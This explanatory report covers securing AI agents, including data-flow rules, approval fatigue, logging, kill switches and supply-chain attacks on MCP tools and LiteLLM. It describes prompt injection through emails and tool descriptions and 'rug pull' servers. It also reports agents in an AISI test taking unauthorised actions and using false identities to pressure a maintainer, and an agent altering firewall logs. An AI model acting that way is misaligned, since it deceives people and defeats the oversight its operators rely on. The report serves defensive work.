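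Extra layers help most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two barriers fails against one attempt in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 attempts. If one configuration error disables both, they fail together once in ten. Two sandboxes with the same settings, installed by the same script, may fail together almost as often as either fails alone. A sandbox on the agent's machine and a network rule on separate equipment, managed from a different account, should be closer to independent.

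ASD's *Securing AI testing environments* asks organisations to model how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, and to use lessons from incidents and evaluations to improve later tests. In the joint guidance, ASD and its partners give similar advice for everyday deployments. They want operators to assess regularly whether an agent can get past communication barriers, input filters and other safeguards, which an organisation has not tested if it has only confirmed that the agent does its job.

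Technical barriers may matter less as agents improve. According to ICAEW's summary of an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), human vigilance is more crucial than technical barriers with more capable agents. Even if so, the barriers are still worth having, because an agent can make hundreds of calls before anyone reads an alert, and a spending cap or a closed network connection limits the damage in the meantime.

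### Harm from permitted actions

Each limit so far applies to one action or to a running total of similar actions. Some harm arises only from combinations. An agent is especially exposed to data theft if it can do all of the following:

- read private data;
- read untrusted content, meaning text that an outsider could have written;
- send information out of the organisation.

In the simplest theft, an outsider's text instructs an agent to send private data away. This requires an agent that can read private data, read outsiders' text and send messages, so removing any one of these abilities blocks it. An agent that can't send anything may still produce a misleading summary, but it has no direct way to pass private files on. An agent without access to private data has nothing confidential to leak. If an agent reads only its own user's text, an outsider cannot plant an instruction. A company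 that approves the three abilities at different times, perhaps for different projects, may never notice that one agent now has them all.

An email assistant has all three from the start, because its job is to read private messages, many of them from outsiders, and send replies. Suppose a company limits its assistant to searching the mailbox, reading messages and replying to people already in the user's address book. The assistant can send no more than 20 messages a day, all during office hours, from a sandbox that connects only to the mail server. These rules would stop it from sending the mailbox to a stranger or sending thousands of messages. Several harms could still occur through permitted actions:

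- A supplier in the address book hides an instruction in an email, and the assistant replies with a competitor's prices from another message.
- The assistant agrees to a delivery date that the company can't meet.
- Hidden text leads the assistant to leave a fraud warning out of the user's morning summary. Writing the summary requires no outgoing message, so there is no call to refuse.
- The assistant quotes the hidden text in a message to a colleague, whose own assistant reads it as coming from a trusted sender.

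ASD and its partners recommend data loss prevention controls designed for agents. Data loss prevention software checks outgoing material for confidential content. It could recognise a bank account number or a phrase such as "board only", but it might miss a competitor's prices if the assistant had rewritten them in an ordinary sentence. The agencies also say that LLM agents should consider how far they can trust each data source when making decisions, but this depends on the model's judgement, which hidden text can influence.

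### Data-flow rules outside the model

Ordinary code can track where information came from and decide where it may go. The joint guidance's advice on explicit control flows would cover part of a design for this, but the guidance does not describe a complete one. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find the meeting date in Priya's latest email and send it to Tom. A data-flow design could handle the request as follows.

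1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a plan with three steps: find the email, extract a date and send the date to Tom.
2. Ordinary code fetches the email and attaches a label with its source and permitted readers. Priya sent it to the project team, so the permitted readers are the members of that team.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a date. The code rejects anything that is not a date and gives the result the same label as the email.
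4. Before sending the date, the code checks that Tom is in the project team and that his address came from the user's address book and not from the email.

If the email contains an instruction to send salary records to an outsider, the instruction never reaches the planning model, and the second model has no tool that could carry it out. The design builds on the earlier idea of separating a reader agent from an actuator agent and using labels to control what passes between them.

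When the assistant combines two pieces of information, only people who may read both should receive the result:

readers of the combined text = readers of A ∩ readers of B

For example, if a summary draws on a board paper and an email to the project team, the assistant may send it only to someone who is both a director and a team member. The table compares these rules with the limits on single actions.

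| Harm from the email assistant | Limits on single actions | Data-flow rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sends private files to a stranger | Stopped by the address-book rule | Stopped |
| Sends a competitor's prices to a supplier | Not stopped | Stopped if the label is correct |
| Sends a false date that Priya's email contains | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Leaves a fraud warning out of a summary | Not stopped | Not stopped |
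| Passes hidden text to a colleague's assistant | Not stopped | Stopped only if that assistant also uses the label |

The rules can prevent a leak but cannot establish whether a permitted message is true. In the example, the second model could return a false date planted in the email, and Tom would receive it because it has the right format and label.

These limits reduce the number of tasks the assistant can complete. If the user tells it to do whatever Priya asks for in her email, the planning model cannot write the steps without the email's contents. The company could refuse such requests, or let the assistant propose a second plan after reading the email and ask the user to approve it. Labels also become more restrictive as the assistant combines sources. The user may be the only permitted reader of a summary of 20 emails, even if every sentence in it is harmless.

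How many tasks an organisation would lose depends on how the rules are designed as well as on the work, as with the defences tested in *Ajar*. The organisation could measure this by running its own common requests with the rules on and off, and counting the tasks that fail and those that need an exception.

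## Human approval, monitoring and the power to stop an agent

Spending caps and data-flow rules cannot tell whether a delivery date is realistic or whether an email will offend a supplier. A person in the accounts department often can, if she sees the action in time and has the facts to judge it. The NCSC's August advice therefore asks organisations to match human oversight to the harm an agent could do by acting unexpectedly. Turner reports that it distinguishes three levels:

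- Human in the loop: a person approves actions before they happen.
- Human on the loop: a person monitors the agent and can intervene.
- Human out of the loop: the agent works without human review.

A person who must approve an agent's actions can block a harmful one before it takes effect, even one that no rule covers. But the reviewer can judge only what the approval request shows, and an email to a supplier may look harmless even though hidden text prompted the agent to write it. The reviewer also can't catch omissions, such as a fraud warning left out of a morning summary.

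A person monitoring an agent ("on the loop") can notice patterns that single requests don't reveal, such as the agent opening 900 invoices to answer a question about one. But if that person takes ten minutes to notice an alert and respond, an agent making two calls a second will have made another 1,200 calls. If nobody approves or monitors the agent's actions, only automatic limits can prevent harm, and people learn about any harm those limits miss from the logs or a complaint. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends keeping human oversight alongside technically enforced controls.

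The summary of the advice in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) includes a more cautious option, an agent that only suggests actions for a person to carry out. Even then, a recommendation can influence which evidence the person notices and which option looks normal, as the University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* points out.

### Which actions need approval

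ASD and its partners want a human to approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it. Their examples are system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. Approval is still needed if organisations follow their advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, because a low-risk task can contain a high-impact step. For example, an agent that tidies a list of suppliers may delete entries it identifies as duplicates.

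The agencies ask organisations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A rough calculation shows how the three combine. Approval is worth its cost when

chance of error × loss that nobody can undo × share of errors the reviewer catches > cost of the review

Making an agent's action reversible can do more good than adding an approval step. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong supplier record once in every 1,000 deletions, and each lost record costs the company £20,000. The average loss is £20 per deletion. A reviewer who catches half the errors saves £10 per deletion, for a check that costs perhaps £1 in staff time. If the company has a tested backup and can restore the record for £20, the average loss falls to 2p per deletion, and the same reviewer saves only 1p.

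The calculation gives an average loss, which is a poor guide when one loss could close the business. Errors are also much more likely when an attacker is trying to cause them, so a company should assume a higher likelihood of error for any agent that reads text from outsiders.

The table applies the three criteria to the invoice agent. The ratings are illustrative, and another company might reasonably choose differently.

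| Action | Impact if wrong | Likelihood | Can staff undo it? | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | Low | Fairly high | Yes, nobody has received it | None until someone sends it |
| Acknowledge a known supplier's email | Low | Moderate | No, but an apology usually suffices | Monitor |
| Correct a supplier's phone number | Low | Moderate | Yes, if the system keeps the old one | Monitor, with spot checks |
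| Pay a £2,000 invoice | High | Low | Seldom | Approve |
| Change a supplier's bank details | High | Low, unless someone attacks | Only before the next payment | Approve, after phoning the supplier |
| Delete a supplier's records | High | Low | Only from a tested backup | Approve, or withhold the right |

According to ASD and its partners, system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, hidden text that influenced its action could also influence its judgment about whether that action needed approval. The harness, the software that runs the agent, should check each tool call and its details against the operator's table of which calls need approval, and hold those that do. The agent may ask for help in other cases, but it may not skip a required approval.

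Operators can misjudge risk too. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, told ITPro that researchers still need to work out how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions really are low risk. He was discussing automated cyber defence, where blocking a network route that looks unused may cut off a customer nobody knew about.

For moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, and for high stakes they want a person's approval as well. The approving agents should run on different models where possible, so they are less likely to fail together.

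### How people respond to approval requests

Approval protects a company only if the approver reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this safeguard often fails. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Over time this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

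In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because they would also approve 97% if 3% of requests were harmful and they refused exactly those. Anthropic says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. Hyrax, a software vendor, relays results from Anthropic in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start. Some may not have recognised the danger, or may have taken less care in a test than they would with their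 own files.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier to check commands, and it caught 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The company has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt users less, and a catch rate does not show how many harmless commands the classifier blocked. Even so, the classifier caught far more than the testers did. If the testers' mistakes were independent of the classifier's, a person with the testers' overall catch rate would find about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

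Research from outside the company suggests the same. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on a mode that allows every action without asking, often called "YOLO mode", because the alternative was to answer hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so approving a routine-looking set-up script could authorise anything the script contained. The sample includes only failures, so it cannot show how often approval works.

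Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that an agent's persistence after a refusal can also confuse its user. One interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent continue with another approach and could not tell whether it was still staying within the intended boundary. A refusal should therefore apply to the outcome as well as the command. If a user refuses to let an agent delete a folder, the harness should also hold a later request to overwrite the folder's contents.

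These findings support making fewer and better approval requests. The University of Kent warns that staff asked to approve hundreds of low-risk recommendations are less likely to scrutinise them carefully, while everyone feels that someone has managed the risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that each request show whether the user could recover from the action. Asking users to approve a whole plan before work starts may also help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them, though some may reject a plan only because they prefer another method.

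### Deleting live data

Human approval can prevent some mistaken deletions, but other controls have to prevent the rest. Suppose a company asks an agent to clear old test records, and the agent, which has credentials for both the test database and the live customer database, picks the live one by mistake. The user will probably approve the deletion if the request reads only "run cleanup script", but she has a real chance to stop it if the request reads "delete 12,000 customer records from the live database; no backup since Friday".

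If she had switched on automatic approval, as users had in 80 of the 290 reports, even a well-written request would have made no difference. Separating access to the test and live databases would still protect the live records, because an agent with credentials only for the test database could not delete them, whatever its user had approved. A copy of the database made before the task would let staff reverse a deletion, provided the agent could not delete the copy too.

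Anthropic notes that the drawback of isolation is having to configure each new capability. For an agent near live customer data, that work is easier to justify than relying on an approver to stay attentive.

### When an agent tries to persuade the reviewer

A reviewer may also face an agent that uses deception to get approval. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cyber-security challenge with internet access, and disabled some of their developers' safeguards to test the limits of what they could do. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the agents took unauthorised actions outside the exercise in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

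ICAEW says the Institute identified human review as critical to limiting the damage. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* cites the same episode as a reason to doubt how much protection approval will give as agents become more capable. Many approvers have less reason to be wary than the maintainer, who was reviewing a stranger's code. An employee, for example, may spend all day approving requests from her own company's agent. The harness should therefore take the facts in an approval request, such as the supplier's recorded account number, from the systems involved and keep them separate from the agent's explanation.

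### What to log, and where

Monitoring and investigation both depend on records. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to analyse an agent's actions in near real time and afterwards, using both its transcripts and the logs of its surroundings, such as network traffic and proxy activity. ASD and its partners add changes of identity and privilege, memory, and the sources an agent retrieved. For one payment, a useful record would include:

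- the agent's identity, the person it was acting for and a task number;
- the documents it retrieved;
- the tool call, with any reason the model gave for it;
- the harness's decision, who approved the call and what the approver saw;
- the payment service's response.

An agent's transcript is not enough for monitoring because tools may operate outside the monitored part of the system. For example, the transcript may show that the agent called an export tool but not where the tool sent the file.

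An agent that can write to its own logs could add false entries or delete evidence, as the patching agent did with the firewall logs. The harness should send each entry to a separate service that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones, and the agent should have no credentials for that service. The NCSC wants logs that nobody can alter once written, where possible. The agencies would also require a person to review and approve any request to delete logs.

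An immutable log can still contain false statements if it records the model's stated reasons, because those are generated text. ASD and its partners recommend monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with system logs and flag differences between what it said it would do and what it did. If an agent reports checking one invoice but the database recorded 900 searches, staff should trust the database record.

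Long tasks produce logs that few people can read. The harness sends the model the accumulated text again at each step, so a log of every full input repeats most of its contents. If each step adds 1,000 words, the log after n steps contains

1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 words

For 100 steps, that is 5.05 million words, of which only 100,000 are new. Storing only the new words removes the repetition, but at 250 words a minute an investigator would still need almost seven hours to read them. She also cannot rely on running the task again to see what happened, because the same input may lead to different actions. The agencies recommend combining automated analysis with human review. Software could pick out refused calls, privilege changes and payments, and a person could then read the steps around each one.

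### A wrong payment by several agents

Logs are hardest to interpret when several agents share a task. In one scenario from the joint guidance, agents for planning, retrieval and execution work together to approve payments or update records, and the result is wrong. Because each agent made only part of the decision, the logs are scattered and the reasoning is opaque, the organisation struggles to explain the error, assign responsibility or show that it followed the rules.

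The agencies do not say what went wrong, but one possibility is that the planning agent asks for "the amount for this supplier" and the retrieval agent returns £18,400, the total for the year, instead of £1,840, the amount of the open invoice. The execution agent then pays £18,400 to the correct account. All three calls are within the agents' permissions, and no log contains an error message.

An investigator could follow the figure from one agent to the next using a shared task number and the unified log of messages between agents that ASD and its partners recommend. She would find that the request was ambiguous and that nothing compared the payment with the invoice. The agencies also suggest Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), which looks for the causes of an incident in the system as a whole. In this example, replacing the retrieval agent would still leave the payment unchecked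 against the invoice. An approval request that showed the invoice and the payment side by side could have prevented the loss.

Responsibility shouldn't depend on which agent made the mistake. DIGIT reports that the NCSC wants a person to be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it receives. The finance manager might be responsible for the payment process and the IT manager for the agents' permissions, but the company has to decide this before a payment goes wrong, while nobody has a reason to avoid the blame.

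### Stopping an agent

The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner notes that this may take more than ending the agent's process, and that the advice includes ways to restrict its network access quickly and cut its connection to the model. An organisation could stop the invoice agent as follows.

1. A named person on duty orders the stop. She needs the authority to do so alone, even if it delays the month's payments.
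2. Staff block the agent's network access and its connection to the model. Without the model, the agent can't generate new tool calls, but calls already in a queue may still run.
3. They revoke the credentials tied to its identity, including refresh tokens and any grants to sub-agents.
4. They cancel scheduled payments and unsent messages in the systems that hold them.
5. They save the logs and a copy of the agent's memory for investigators.
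6. They restore damaged data from a backup, and return the agent to an earlier version before anyone restarts it.

The last step is to recover both the system and its records. The agencies recommend rolling the system back to a version known to behave well, but this won't bring back deleted records. Those have to be restored separately, and restoring them won't remove a malicious instruction from the agent's memory. Neither method can recall an email the agent has already sent.

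Many organisations may be unable to stop an agent at night. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx told Professional Security that someone must be able to do so without holding a meeting, at 2 a.m. if necessary. Andrew Bolster of Black Duck, another security company, said that in its research 84% of teams wanted human review before an agent's output went near production, but only 30% had a formally governed process for AI coding tools. Both companies sell related services, but any organisation can check how quickly it can stop an agent by timing a rehearsal outside office hours. The agencies also advise testing incident procedures.

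Outsiders, such as website owners, are sometimes the first to notice that an agent is misbehaving. The NCSC wants an agent's outside activity to be easy to trace to the agent's owner, so that outsiders know whom to contact. Examples include using internet addresses that others can look up and putting identifying information in outgoing messages.

Eurasia Review argues that once an agent has been stopped, there should be a structured record of its assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. The record would also cover near misses. A company that records only actual harm would have no entry for a forbidden payment that a clerk happened to refuse.

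### Agents that act faster than people can review

Critics object that human oversight cannot keep up with agents. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* argues that people cannot audit decisions made at machine speed, so their approval becomes a formality that adds delay and a false sense of security. An opinion piece in SiliconANGLE (2026) predicts that any agent governance that depends on a human in the loop will fail at scale.

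Having a person approve every action is impractical for a fast agent. An agent that makes two calls a second makes 7,200 an hour. At 30 seconds per review, one person can check 120 an hour, so a single agent would need 60 reviewers. If only one call in 1,000 needed approval, one person could review the hour's requests, about seven, in less than four minutes.

ASD and its partners acknowledge that agents can act faster than humans can monitor them, so harmful behaviour may go unnoticed. They recommend reserving human approval for high-impact actions, using automatic monitoring that can pause an agent, and putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The NCSC goes further in its May post, treating an agent as not ready to deploy if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain it. On this view, a company that cannot supervise an agent at full speed should slow it down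 or give it less to do.

That reply works for invoices, where a payment can usually wait until morning. It works less well for urgent, high-impact tasks, such as disconnecting a server during a cyber attack. A person may respond too late, but a mistaken disconnection could halt the business. According to ITPro, the NCSC's September advice for defenders is to automate the lowest-risk actions, which often means advising a person without changing a system directly. Under that advice, the agent would identify the server and prepare the disconnection, and a member of staff would order it, which would leave the attacker inside for a few more minutes.

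## Third-party tools and integrations

Approval requests and agent transcripts do not show what a tool does after the agent calls it. If the developer of the invoice agent's email tool added code that sent a copy of every message to a stranger, the approval request and transcript would still look normal. ASD and its partners warn that compromised third-party components can be very difficult to detect in agents.

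### Why a tool is a double risk

A tool is a program that runs with whatever access its host gives it. The email tool needs the key to the company's mail account. If it runs on the same machine and account as the rest of the agent, it can probably read the key to the invoice database too. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, describes this problem in agent skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that give an agent a new ability. Nothing separates a skill from the agent's own authority, so installing a malicious one hands over complete control of the agent's identity. A malicious tool would gain much less if it ran in its own sandbox with a key that grants only the access it needs.

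The other risk is prompt injection through a tool's text. The model chooses among tools by reading their descriptions, and each tool's output goes back into the model's input. The tool's author controls both, so either can contain malicious instructions. Conventional software doesn't have this problem. A payroll program that includes a malicious package will run the package's code, but the text of the package's documentation has no effect on what the program does.

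A tool's description can pose a risk even if it contains no harmful instruction. ASD and its partners note that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. If a supplier describes a mediocre search tool as the best choice for every financial question, agents may choose it over a better one, and the supplier will see the questions they send.

A sandbox can stop a tool's code from reading other files, but the tool's output still reaches the model. Checking the output is too late if the code has already copied a file, so an organisation needs controls on both the code and the output.

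### How the Model Context Protocol connects tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an information sheet on the protocol's security, calls it the de facto standard. TechInformed lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code among the products that have adopted it. MCP appeals to developers because they don't have to write a new connection for every pairing of agent and tool. Five agents and 20 tools would need up to 100 separate connections, but with a common protocol each of the 25 programs needs only one.

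An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, and an MCP client is the part of the harness that connects to it. They work together like this:

1. The client connects to the server and asks which tools it offers.
2. The server replies with each tool's name, its description and the details it needs.
3. The client adds the descriptions to the model's input.
4. When the model generates a tool call, the client passes it to the server and brings back the output.

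Some servers are packages that a user installs on her own computer. Others run on the supplier's computers, where she can't inspect the code.

According to its documentation, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) cannot enforce its own security principles, so the developers of clients and servers have to. The NSA found that once a user has approved a server, it can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without further approval.

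An agent may also connect to several servers at once, and the model reads all their tool descriptions together. The NSA cites a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for WhatsApp messages and to a malicious server. The malicious server gave a harmless description of its tool at installation, then changed it after its second use. The new description led the agent to expose messages from the trusted server. A reviewer who assessed each server separately on the day of installation would probably have approved both.

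### Five kinds of attack

The attacks differ mainly in when a careful buyer could notice them.

- Familiar name: someone publishes a malicious tool under the name of a known product, or one close to it. The agencies call this "squatting". The buyer could notice by checking who published the tool.
- Misleading description: the tool's text misstates what it does, oversells it or hides instructions to the model. The buyer could notice by reading the full description that the model receives, which may be longer than the summary on a web page.
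- Later change: a tool works properly until people trust it, and then an update makes it harmful. Security researchers call this a "rug pull". There is nothing to notice at the time of purchase.
- Compromised package: the tool's own code is sound, but an attacker has altered a package it relies on. The buyer would have to look beneath the tool.
- Loading at run time: the agent or a tool downloads a package in the middle of a task. Nobody can review it beforehand, because nobody knows which package it will be.

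The NSA reports that some software automatically looks up tools by name, both among local programs and in public registries. If an outsider publishes a tool with the same name as one of an organisation's internal tools, the agent may load the outsider's version.

Attackers who steal an integration's tokens, as they did from Salesloft, can use them without changing the tool. The remedies are to make tokens expire and to revoke stolen ones.

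### A bad tool among cooperating agents

In the joint guidance's scenario of agents that keep planning the same work, described earlier, a third-party tool causes further harm. While the system is short of resources, an agent selects a malicious or misconfigured tool, and harmful instructions in the tool's output compromise a second agent. The other agents trust that agent's messages, so it can spread incorrect information and reach sensitive documents in the store the system searches for answers.

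The agents in this scenario choose their own tools when something goes wrong, and they tend to switch to a more powerful tool after a weaker one fails. An attacker who can make a good tool fail may therefore not need to make a bad one look especially attractive.

Checking each agent's identity would not stop the spread, because the second agent is genuine and sends its messages with valid credentials. An allowlist would help earlier by preventing the first agent from selecting an unapproved tool. The agencies cite no case in which the whole chain occurred, but parts of it have occurred separately.

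### Incidents of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported a malicious MCP server called postmark-mcp. It posed as the email delivery service Postmark, according to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party*. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as users expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

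Koi's chief technology officer called it the first malicious MCP server seen in real use, and the company said the server had stolen thousands of emails. The number of victims is uncertain. The Stack reports 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 in total. Both figures can be right if most downloads came within about a week. But the total covers every version, and one organisation may download a package many times, so the number of affected organisations was probably well below 1,643.

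Public marketplaces for agent skills had a larger problem a few months later. The security company Koi audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the AI assistant OpenClaw, and found that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious (The Hacker News, 2026). Of these, 335 included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that was really a program for stealing passwords and other data from Apple computers. Bitdefender, another security company, reported about 17% for the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks, according to Unit 42. Both companies sell protection, and the samples come from a new marketplace that one campaign had flooded with malicious skills, so neither figure is a good estimate for other marketplaces. But they do show that a listing in a public marketplace is not evidence that anyone has checked the skill.

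The best-documented cases involve LiteLLM, a software package that lets an application send requests to many companies' AI models. Attackers published harmful versions of it twice in 2026.

The first attack came on 24 March, after a compromise of the security scanner Trivy exposed a key that could publish new versions of LiteLLM. The fullest account is the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public registry from which most users install Python packages. The harmful versions collected credentials from the computers that installed them. A user first reported the package 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. Thirteen users reported it in total, and PyPI blocked it after 2 hours 32 minutes. By then people and automated systems had downloaded the harmful versions more than 119,000 times.

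LiteLLM executives Dholakia and Jaff (2026) said in *Security Townhall Updates* that the packages were live for about 40 minutes, much less than PyPI's figure. PyPI's figure fits the number of downloads better, because at LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would produce only 68,000, even if every user had received a harmful version.

In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data from the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Such a link does not prove that the attackers got into a company's systems.

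*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the second attack, on 21 October, to May, when staff accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. They removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the system and found a token with owner-level access to all of the company's code. The company had given its experimental agent platform that token so that agents could propose code changes, which required far less access.

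A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, and the attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers. Wang adds that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

The harmful version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes, and versions for Docker, a system for packaging and running software, stayed up for about two and a half hours. The harmful code ran whenever Python started, even in applications that never used LiteLLM. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access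 to.

### What a survey of public MCP servers found

Incidents don't show how common weaknesses are in public tools. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) surveyed MCP servers on the public internet in four rounds during July 2026. It found more than 21,000 detectable server instances, confirmed 640 as production servers, and tested 414 of those interactively.

The tests found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, including SQL injection. Of the servers tested, 91.8% did not use OAuth to authenticate callers. On the confirmed servers, 687 tool instances could run commands on the host computer without access controls. Within three days, 41.6% of the confirmed servers had disappeared.

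A missing login is not always a flaw, since a server that publishes weather forecasts may have no need to identify its users. A tool that runs commands without a login is much harder to justify. Padilla takes the disappearances as a sign that people deploy servers quickly and without security review, though short-lived tests would produce the same pattern. The survey covers only servers that anyone can reach over the internet, not tools on users' own computers, and it measures carelessness more than malice.

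There is less evidence of deliberately misleading tool descriptions than of harmful code in tools, and the studies disagree. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,899 open-source servers in which 5.5%, or about 104, showed signs of tool poisoning, where text in a tool's description manipulates the model. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found only six suspicious cases in the registry mcp.so. Four were demonstrations, and the other two could confuse a model about which tool to use. The studies used different scanners and definitions, so the true rate is unclear.

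### What each control stops

Besides the allowlist of tools and versions described earlier, ASD and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry of third-party components from verified sources, using neutral tool descriptions and checking what tools return. Their advice to verify approved versions regularly implies a review before each update, but each of these controls leaves a gap.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
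|---|---|---|
| Trusted registry | A lookalike tool that nobody in the organisation approved | An approved tool after its supplier turns malicious or loses control of it |
| Allowlist with pinned versions | Automatic updates, and packages the agent tries to load during a task | Code that was already harmful on approval |
| Review before each update | Visible changes, such as an extra email recipient | Well-hidden or compiled code |
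| Neutral descriptions | Sales language and hidden instructions in descriptions | Harmful code, and instructions in outputs |
| Validated outputs | Instructions where the tool should return a date or an amount | False values in the right format, and code that acts by itself |

A useful registry entry records the tool's publisher, the address it comes from, its approved version, its privileges and the employee responsible for it. The agent should be able to install tools only from this registry. Public marketplaces cannot replace it. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites a study of six marketplaces in which more than half of the listed MCP projects were invalid or of low value. The NSA advises organisations to choose MCP projects that are still maintained, since many popular servers no longer are.

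Pinning means the harness installs one exact version of a package until someone deliberately changes it. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March were unpinned and took the newest version. The same method gives about 21% for October, based on 49,000 downloads, 23 million installations a week and 104 minutes of exposure. More users may have pinned their versions or delayed updates after the first attack, but the comparison is rough because the October figures come from different companies.

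A version number or label alone is a weak pin, because someone may be able to attach it to different code. In October, Docker users who asked for "main-stable" received the harmful version. A stronger pin includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the package's contents. If an attacker changes even one character, the fingerprint no longer matches and the installation fails. PyPI recommends lock files, which record these fingerprints for every package an application uses.

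None of this works for a tool that runs on its supplier's computers. The harness could store a fingerprint of the tool's description and block the tool if the description changes. This would catch the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration, but not a change in the supplier's code. The NSA recommends running MCP servers locally where possible, which would also let the organisation pin them. For a service that only the supplier can run, the organisation has to rely on narrow privileges and the contract.

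A digital signature does not solve the problem of later changes either. It can show that a package came from the usual publisher and that nobody has altered it since, but in October LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published the harmful version, so the signature was genuine. The build records for the Docker version, however, gave the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real project's "BerriAI/litellm", according to a finding by the security company Socket that Help Net Security reported. Software that compared the recorded source with the approved one would have detected the extra hyphen, which a person could easily miss.

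Some updates are easier to review than others. Someone comparing versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp would have had one new line to read, but the October version of LiteLLM contained compiled malware, which computers can run but people cannot easily read. An organisation without specialists to review updates can still wait before installing them. PyPI suggests a "cooldown", in which the installer ignores any package less than, for example, three days old. This protects an organisation only if somebody else finds the problem during the wait. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both harmful LiteLLM releases, which were gone within three hours.

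Delaying updates also carries risk, because updates fix vulnerabilities as well as introduce them. An organisation that pins every dependency to a fixed version and never reviews those versions will eventually run software with publicly known vulnerabilities. PyPI therefore advises combining a cooldown with vulnerability scanning, and two popular update programs skip the wait by default for security fixes.

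To keep tool descriptions neutral, the organisation can write its own and have the harness send them to the model instead of the supplier's. A description such as "Returns the invoices for one supplier number" gives the model the information it needs without promoting the tool over its rivals. Someone has to update the descriptions when the tools change, or the model will choose tools based on false information.

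Validation works best on narrow outputs. The harness can require an exchange-rate tool to return a number within a plausible range, but a tool that summarises web pages has to return free text, and no format check can distinguish a faithful summary from one that contains an instruction. The reader and actuator design from the section on least privilege gives more protection here, because the agent that reads the summary has no powerful tools.

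Postmark-mcp shows why the organisation also needs limits outside the tool. Neutral descriptions and validated outputs would not have helped, because the tool's code sent the hidden copy without involving the model. A sandbox that allowed connections only to the mail service might also have let the copy through, since it travelled by ordinary email. A rule in the mail service that accepted only known recipients would have blocked it.

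### The odds across many components

Suppose an agent depends on 20 components, and each has a 1% chance of a compromise in a given year. The 1% is an illustration, not a measured rate. If the compromises are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

Each third-party component adds to the chance that one of them is compromised, so removing a component reduces the risk more reliably than trying to judge whether it is safe. In May 2026, one campaign put malicious versions of more than 170 packages on the JavaScript registry npm and two on PyPI, including a package from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explained that its software was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly rather than through that package.

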